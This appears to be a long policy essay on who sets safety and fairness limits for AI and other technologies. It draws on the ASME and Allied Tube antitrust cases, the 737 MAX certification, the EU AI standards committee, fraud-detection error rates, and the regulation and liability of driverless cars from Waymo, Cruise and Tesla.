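### A letter on official paper

Two Supreme Court cases about private standards meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because the lawsuits revealed what the companies had planned. The earlier case concerns ASME's boiler code, which is otherwise the best example of private standards working well.

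In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market for low-water fuel cutoffs. These devices shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, before the boiler overheats. Hydrolevel's version, unlike its rival's, waited briefly before acting.

John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the code for heating boilers. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff could include a delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted an answer saying that the cutoff had to act immediately and that a delay gave no assurance of safety. ASME sent the answer out on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used it to tell customers that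 Hydrolevel's product broke the code, which was law in 46 states.

Hydrolevel complained in 1972. By then James had become chairman, and he helped draft part of ASME's response. ASME confirmed the intent of the first letter but conceded that the code did not forbid delays. Customers still stayed away, and Hydrolevel sued. McDonnell & Miller's owner and the insurer settled, but ASME fought the case. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against ASME 6 to 3. It held that an association is liable under antitrust law when its officers use the authority it has given them to harm a competitor, even if it neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. Justice Harry Blackmun called ASME "in reality an extragovernmental agency" and reasoned that liability would push such bodies to police their own officers.

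Hardin could do the damage without changing the code because ASME's procedure let a subcommittee chairman answer questions about it on his own. AI standards will raise many questions of interpretation, such as whether "representative" test data must include seasonal workers. The people who answer them will need as much supervision as the people who write the standards.

### Four votes in a hall

The steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) broke none of the National Fire Protection Association's rules when they took it over. The association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires. Supporters said plastic was easier to install and less likely to cause short circuits, while opponents said it would give off toxic fumes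 in a fire. The members still had to vote on the proposal at the annual meeting.

Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic, spending more than $100,000 on their memberships and attendance. The recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them where to sit and when to vote, and plastic lost by 394 to 390. If all 230 voted as instructed, the other members favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

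Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it had in effect been lobbying governments, since they routinely adopted the code, and that American law protects lobbying even when a company wants to hurt a rival. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7 to 2. Justice William Brennan wrote that no government had given the association official authority, and that some of the people voting had a financial interest in the result. The dissenters feared that the ruling would discourage companies from helping to write useful codes.

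Antitrust law checks private committees mainly when one company uses a committee against another. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because they had lost sales and had lawyers. If every vendor of fraud-detection software agreed on a lenient way of counting wrongful flags, none of them would lose anything, and a claimant whose payment stopped would struggle to bring an antitrust case.

### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

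A public regulator can also depend on an industry's experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed aircraft makers' employees to check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this authority, and some 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first handed Boeing 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX, and that by November 2016 it had handed over 79 of 91.

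The MAX had new software, called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing let it move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but Boeing did not put it in its certification documents, and key FAA engineers told the inspector general that they had not known. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to a fault within four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. MCAS acted on false readings in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

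The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the slow reaction and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. But an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation worked well on the whole and should continue. The FAA probably could not have certified every part of an airliner with its own staff. The House committee's evidence better supports the narrower claim that a regulator cannot decide what to check itself if the company chooses what to tell it.

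Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and managers who interfere with those employees risk fines. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move flight controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA must examine assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates work on critical features. In 2024 a panel required by the act found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, mainly through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs.

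Boeing's engineers at least had an FAA office overseeing them. Napolitano (2026) points out in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the Act lets most companies that make high-risk systems for hiring, credit, education or welfare assess their own products, with no outside audit before use.

### Who sits on Europe's AI committee

CEN-CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 writes the tests for those assessments. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that companies and consultancies employed more than half of the about 140 committee members whose employers it had identified. The group also counted 23 academics and 13 people from civil society, according to the article *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

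A survey of the committee begun in March 2025 found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of its experts, according to the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. This result and critics' count of a business majority can both be right, because they may classify self-employed consultants differently. If 40 of 100 experts work for companies, 20 are self-employed consultants and 40 come from universities, charities and public bodies, counting the consultants as business gives a 60 per cent business majority, while counting them as independents gives a 60 per cent non-business majority.

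Outsiders cannot find out who influences the standard by looking up the committee's members. The committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent, and its working documents may not be shared outside the participating bodies. Even ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unions produce to open up the process, refers readers to their national body for project details.

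Headcounts are also a poor measure of voting power, because national bodies cast the votes. They matter more for drafting, particularly on the fast track, which can skip the formal vote. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked about a plenary that the committee had held in Microsoft's Dublin office. The European Commission (2025) answered that a university had hosted the next one, in Bath. The venue of a meeting is very weak evidence of influence either way. The leadership posts are better evidence, and some of them support the committee's defenders. The EU-funded association for small businesses leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group.

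Those groups have little money. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, and both sums cover European standards on every subject. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back.

### When a private text becomes law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice changed what the public can demand of these committees. In the first, a builder had put up a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued for the cost of repairs, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such stone. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard becomes part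 of EU law once the Official Journal has cited it, even though a private body wrote it. The court relied partly on the fact that the Commission orders the standard, must monitor the work in detail and decides whether to cite the result. The standard still did not bind the Irish judges on what the contract required.

People need to be able to read standards that are part of the law. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Ireland's Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys such as chemistry sets and one on nickel. The Commission refused because of copyright, and a lower EU court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both, holding that the rule of law requires free access to EU law and that an overriding public interest therefore justified disclosure.

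The ruling helps readers of EN 18286, but it does not cover the ISO standards that Hadfield and Clark had to buy. The Commission also reads it narrowly. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so there is no overriding public interest in disclosing drafts, minutes or lists of members, and that publishing them would hurt CEN-CENELEC's business. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026 to the Commission's president, notes that the judges took no position on minutes or lists of participants. Anybody can comment on a draft during the public consultation, but citizens have no clear right to find out who proposed a particular clause.

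### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the AI committee to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, with published affiliations, open minutes, declared interests and a better balance of members. The Ombudsman examines how EU institutions behave but cannot order them to change.

The Commission answered that its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying such a rule to the committee would shut out AI companies and their expertise. That is a good argument against excluding the companies, but it does not explain why the public may not know who employs the members. On that point, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

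Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, gives standards a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to include more civil society groups. She still encouraged it to use its powers to make the bodies more open and made several suggestions, which her office announced two days later.

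Some of the Commission's record supports her finding on review. In February 2025 about a dozen officials checked every draft AI standard and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. The Commission also refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of a proper quality system, partly because the international standard and the AI Act understand "risk" differently. But the Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. When the law requires only what is "appropriate", a lenient limit on error rates is difficult to call a mismatch.

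According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), rules the Commission proposed in October would make it easier for smaller firms to take part in standard-setting and would let other standards organisations contribute.

### The defence of private committees

Mueller and Yoo accept that private standards are open to capture, but they think that better procedures can manage the problem and that government is no less open to it.

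The Allied Tube vote partly supports Mueller and Yoo. Industry was divided, and the plastic makers had persuaded the panel and most of the ordinary members. Mueller and Yoo's rule that each group of participants must separately agree would have weakened the steel companies' tactic, since their 230 recruits would have counted as one interest. The EU has tried a similar balance in the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which elected two co-chairs in November, one for commercial and one for non-commercial members (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

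Public rule-making in Brussels gives them more evidence. In *By Invitation Only*, a report for Transparency International EU, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) examined the first "omnibus" law, which cut companies' duties on sustainability and is separate from the amendment to the AI Act. They found that closed consultations had over-represented large companies and firms linked to American interests. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared that proposal and two others (Euronews, 2025). Her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) ended those cases in June 2026 without further inquiries. In AI policy, the Commission chose the chair of Siemens as its adviser on industrial AI. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, says the choice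 drew complaints about conflicts of interest.

The same Ombudsman faulted the Commission's own law-making but cleared its supervision of the AI standards. This comparison is slightly too favourable to the committee, because she has authority over EU institutions but not over CEN-CENELEC, and could judge its conduct only through the Commission's oversight. The Commission publishes its commissioners' meetings, so the public could learn who had met them about the omnibus law. Kergueno and colleagues built their case on those records, and nobody could write an equivalent report about the AI committee.

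### Who should choose the error rate

The committee's next important draft, prEN 18283, deals with bias. Napolitano explains that it requires a company to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure of fairness for each risk, and set its own error tolerances before testing. The draft recognises that a company cannot satisfy every measure of fairness at once. Suppose the welfare agency's software catches 80 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest claims in each of two equally sized groups, seasonal workers and everyone else, and that fraud is more common among seasonal workers.

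| | Other claimants | Seasonal workers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 600 |
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 480 |
| Honest claims flagged | 98 | 94 |
| Share of all flags that are wrong | 38% | 16% |

The software is fair by one measure, because honest claimants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, but unfair by another, because a flag is more than twice as likely to be wrong in one group as in the other. To make flags equally reliable, the vendor would have to accept different error rates for the two groups. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they have no technical reason to prefer either measure.

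In *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Two consumer groups argue in BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law should set principles and limits for standard-setting. Yet the European committee's drafts mostly leave these choices to the company. Under prEN 18283, the company records them in a "bias profile" that authorities can inspect, but a flagged claimant has no right to see it.

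A committee can reasonably make a value choice when its members, or the people they represent, bear the losses whichever way it decides. That was roughly true of the boiler code, since owners and insurers paid for both burst boilers and thicker plate. Vendors of fraud-detection software pay for better testing but lose nothing when a wrongly flagged claimant misses her rent. A minister or legislature should therefore set the limit on errors for such software, and the committee should write the test that shows whether a product meets it. A lobbyist may still influence the minister, but the limit and the name of the person who approved it would be public.

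## Proof before use or judgment after harm: self-driving cars

The welfare agency could refuse to switch on its fraud software until the vendor proves that the software meets the limit on wrongful flags, or it could switch it on and leave wrongly flagged claimants to sue. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) listed four factors that should decide between regulation and liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

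Companies usually know more about their own products than regulators do, which favours liability. In the negligence example, a caseworker's check on every flag was worth its cost only if a wrongful flag cost the claimant more than about $383. A regulator who misjudged that figure might make every vendor pay for a check that wasn't worth its cost. Liability also saves enforcement money, because courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too.

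The other two factors favour regulation. At $600 a flag, the check costs $300,000 and prevents $470,400 of harm, so a vendor that skipped it would be negligent under Judge Hand's formula. But if only half the victims sued, the check would save the vendor only $235,200 in damages, and skipping it would be cheaper. A developer worth $10 billion that risks a $100 billion disaster has a similar reason to take too little care, because it cannot lose more than it owns.

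Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. The factors he considered favor liability for some AI systems and regulation for others.

| Factor | Fraud-detection software | Driverless taxi | Model that could help cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | The vendor knows its tests, and the agency knows which flags were wrong | The company, from its cars' sensors | The developer knows most, but nobody knows enough |
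| Can the injurer pay? | Usually | A large company can, a start-up may not | No |
| Will victims sue? | Rarely | Often, because injuries are serious and crashes leave records | They may be unable to trace the harm to the model |
| Cost of each system | A lawsuit costs more than a typical claim is worth, and a test is fairly cheap | Lawsuits are expensive but crashes are few, and proving a low death rate takes years | Testing costs little compared with the possible loss |

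Driverless taxis therefore suit judgment after harm better than the other two systems do. More kinds of institution have acted on them than on any other AI technology, in a field where American regulators had already tried to require proof before use.

### Brakes that failed in service

Congress created what became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 1966 to make carmakers adopt safety technology they would not have developed on their own. Its standards had to be "practicable" and "objective", and companies could challenge them in court before anyone had tried to comply. Mashaw and Harfst count ten such cases between 1968 and 1978 in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, and the agency lost six of them.

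One of the losses was *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), a ruling on truck brakes by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring a truck travelling at 60 miles an hour on a dry road to stop within 217 feet without its wheels locking for more than a moment. To do this, trucks needed stronger brakes and, in practice, antilock devices, small computers that briefly release a brake when a wheel starts to lock. Manufacturers objected, and NHTSA lengthened the distance four times, to 293 feet.

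The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975, and the antilock devices soon began to fail. A freight company checked its trailers and found that 65 per cent of the devices malfunctioned, and in a later survey it found 48 per cent. General Motors also checked and found 59 per cent not working. When the antilock failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife. Greyhound disconnected the devices on its new buses as soon as the buses arrived.

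Before the standard took effect, NHTSA's only reliability testing of vehicles with the new components was one earlier study that left out the higher speeds. It tested three tractor-trailers afterwards. The court accepted that trucks needed better brakes, but ruled that the agency had to make sure its rules did not create "a more dangerous highway environment". It struck down the stopping distances from 60 miles an hour until NHTSA had convincing evidence that the devices worked in use. Other parts of the standard survived, as Levin (1978) told a trailer maker that November in *FMVSS Interpretation*.

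Mashaw and Harfst argue that rulings like this create a circular problem, because manufacturers won't install a technology they dislike until a rule requires it, and the agency can't defend the rule without evidence from vehicles that already have it. The argument is right in general but fits the truck case poorly. Trucks with the new brakes had been on the road for more than a year when NHTSA's lawyers admitted in court that the agency had done no compliance testing since the standard took effect, even though it required verification from manufacturers.

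New antilock and stopping-distance requirements were not due to start phasing in until March 1997, almost 19 years after the ruling (NHTSA, 1996).

### Recalls instead of rules

Courts gave NHTSA much more freedom to use its other power, ordering recalls of defective vehicles. The agency had to show only that more than a trivial number of safety-related parts had failed. It did not need to explain the cause or point to any accident. By the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing ambitious rules and relied on recalls. When it returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required what carmakers were already doing. A 2007 standard on stability control, for example, set a level that 98 per cent of the systems in use already met.

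Mashaw and Harfst doubt that recalls do much for safety. In a federal study of 5,471 crashes, only 2.4 per cent resulted from the vehicle's condition, and about 95 per cent from drivers or roads. They also cite an economic model in which a recall reduces accidents in the affected vehicle model by about 10 per cent, so the evidence is mixed. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) views the system more favourably, as an example of regulation that can adapt as technology changes.

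Driverless cars should make recalls more useful, because software does the driving. Repeatedly misjudging a junction is a defect in the car when the software does it, but not when a human driver does, and a single update can correct that defect across a whole fleet.

NHTSA had not written a performance standard for automated driving when Mashaw and Harfst published in 2017. It had instead issued non-binding guidelines and asked companies for letters describing their safety work. One reason was a 1972 court ruling that an "objective" test must give identical results under identical conditions. If the agency specified a fixed course, engineers could program a car to pass it without making the car safe elsewhere, a problem that published AI benchmarks share. Varying the course would make the test harder to game, but it would also make a carmaker more likely to sue.

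Carmakers complained about the lack of federal rules, because non-binding guidelines do not override state law. By 2016 about 24 states had considered more than 50 bills on self-driving cars, and companies feared a patchwork of requirements. Yet Toyota told NHTSA that it was too soon to set minimum performance levels. The House of Representatives passed a self-driving car bill in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it.

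### Permits and a private standard

American states license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, so a car that drives itself falls under both. Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011. California's legislature followed in 2012 and told the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write the rules. It also required companies to show that they could pay a $5 million judgment, which partly addresses Shavell's concern about injurers who cannot pay.

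California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying the public. Its 2018 rules on public use required a company to certify that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe, but set no maximum crash rate. Texas was more permissive, and in 2017 it barred its cities from regulating driverless cars. In 2025, however, it passed a law requiring companies to get state authorisation for commercial services.

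SAE International, a society of vehicle engineers, defined the levels of automation that regulators use. At Level 2, software steers and brakes but a human must watch the road. At Level 4, the car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions.

The main private safety standard, UL 4600, dates from 2020. It requires a company to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists hazards the company must consider and calls for measurements during use that would reveal a mistaken assumption. But like the European draft on quality management, it lets the company decide how many crashes are acceptable and how many miles to test.

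Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also decides for itself whether each software release is safe enough, using its own framework and safety case. The company says on its safety website that the published crash figures are not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety.

### How many miles prove a car safe

A company could try to prove that its cars are safe by driving them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

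That calculation assumes a perfect record and covers only whether the cars are no worse than human drivers. A company would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would show that the cars' injury rate was no worse than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot prove safety by test-driving alone, and recommended simulation, pilot projects and rules designed to change as evidence arrives.

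By the end of June 2026, ten years later, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the RAND figure. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

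Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts can be calculated from these. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The gaps are far too large to be due to chance, though Waymo chose the method and has an interest in the result.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the insurer-funded IIHS, supports the general finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, excluding incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of the remaining crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

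### What 271 million miles leave open

The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's website counts deaths together with serious injuries and gives no separate death rate. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of RAND's requirement.

The record also includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but the human rate also counts deaths in crashes where the driver was blameless. With one death allowed, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. If each of Waymo's three serious crashes had killed one person, it would be about 710 million.

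The national rate is also an imperfect comparison because it covers motorcycles, rural highways and snow, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in places with little snow. The human benchmark excludes freeways. The national rate also fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to about 1.2 in 2024, and at the 2024 rate the RAND requirement drops to about 250 million miles.

The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo updates its software and keeps adding cities, so its total mileage reflects the fleet's history more than the safety of the current version. If the count must restart with each new version, a company that improves its cars quickly will never finish the proof.

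Rare situations are harder still. Suppose a car meets a certain hazard, such as a police officer redirecting traffic around a fire, once in a million miles. Over 271 million miles, that makes about 271 encounters. Even if the car handled them all correctly, the company could rule out only failure rates above about 1.1 per cent. Failures that don't cause a crash also won't appear in the crash statistics.

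In 2025, for example, Waymo cars in Austin drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company recalled about 3,000 cars to update their software, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the update. These violations would not have appeared in crash totals, since the cars hit no children.

Proof now takes less time, however. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March, which suggests that it had added about 50 million in three months. At that pace it would drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. A company cannot collect strong evidence about deaths before it opens to the public, but with a large fleet it can do so soon afterwards.

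### Banned from the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Six days after the Route 101 incident, the DMV banned the company from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The ban covers carrying the public and testing without a driver, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

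Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country too, although California's order did not require it to. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered these rides, three of them outside California. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company had already halted freeway rides once that year.

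The ban and the crash figures are compatible. A road crew has little protection from a car at freeway speed, so a regulator should not have to wait for the first death to act. But the ban would lead to more crashes if some passengers switched to human drivers who crash more often, and nobody can estimate how many more from Waymo's comparison, because it leaves out freeways. The DMV would have had a stronger case, and Waymo a clearer target, if California had published a limit on how many times a car may enter a closed road per million miles.

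The DMV had used its permits in the same way before. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, accusing it of withholding part of the video, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

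### Juries and driver assistance

The best-known verdict on automated driving concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. In April 2019 George McGee was driving in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

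In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a crash involving Autopilot. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Two California juries had found for Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023, so the Florida verdict does not show how juries will usually decide.

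The claimants argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that its warnings were inadequate. The jury decided that this design and these warnings were not good enough, but it did not have to say how often such software may fail, and another jury could disagree about the same car. But the lawsuit brought out evidence that regulators did not have. Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and an expert hired by the claimants recovered it from the car's computer.

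Liability also had an effect beyond one family, as Tesla settled two other fatal Autopilot cases within weeks of the verdict. But NHTSA had already brought about a change to the product. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add stronger reminders to watch the road. In April 2024, after further crashes, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked.

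### Evidence, threshold and speed

Most of the evidence about driverless safety comes from companies' own cars, but the public can use it mainly because governments required crash reports. California has required them since 2014 and NHTSA since 2021. Neither requires companies to report how many miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

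Nobody in government has defined "safe enough" as a number. Legislatures called for safe cars, California had companies certify that they were satisfied their cars were safe, UL 4600 requires a reasoned argument for safety, and Waymo decided for itself what was safe enough. Regulators and juries have since ruled that particular behaviour was not safe enough, which gives companies a growing list of things to avoid but no target to meet.

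The institutions differed most in speed.

| Institution | What prompted it | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's DMV | Waymo cars enter a closed road, November 2026 | Freeway ban | 6 days |
| California's DMV | Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | Permit suspension | 22 days |
| NHTSA | Its investigation of Autopilot opens, August 2021 | Recall of over two million cars | 28 months |
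| Federal jury | Fatal crash in Key Largo, April 2019 | $243 million verdict against Tesla | 75 months |
| NHTSA | Court strikes down truck stopping distances, April 1978 | New antilock rules begin to apply, March 1997 | 19 years |

Banning a car from a road is much easier than designing a brake standard, but the permit still explains much of the DMV's speed. The department withdrew a permission it had given, without having to prove a defect to a jury or write a rule for the whole industry. Waymo now has to satisfy the department before its cars can return.

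Such a permit combines the two approaches that Shavell compared. It requires some proof before use, allows limited operation that produces more evidence, and lets the regulator stop the system before anyone sues. For driverless cars, this is better than relying on verdicts that come six years after a death, or requiring 275 million miles of driving in advance, which would have kept Waymo off the road for years while human drivers caused more injuries.

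This approach depends on the regulator learning about failures quickly. A driver on Interstate 280 filmed the Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol, and the video spread online. Passers-by can't see a benefit payment fail to arrive, so a permit for the welfare agency's software would need to require reports of every wrongful flag, along with the number of honest claims processed.
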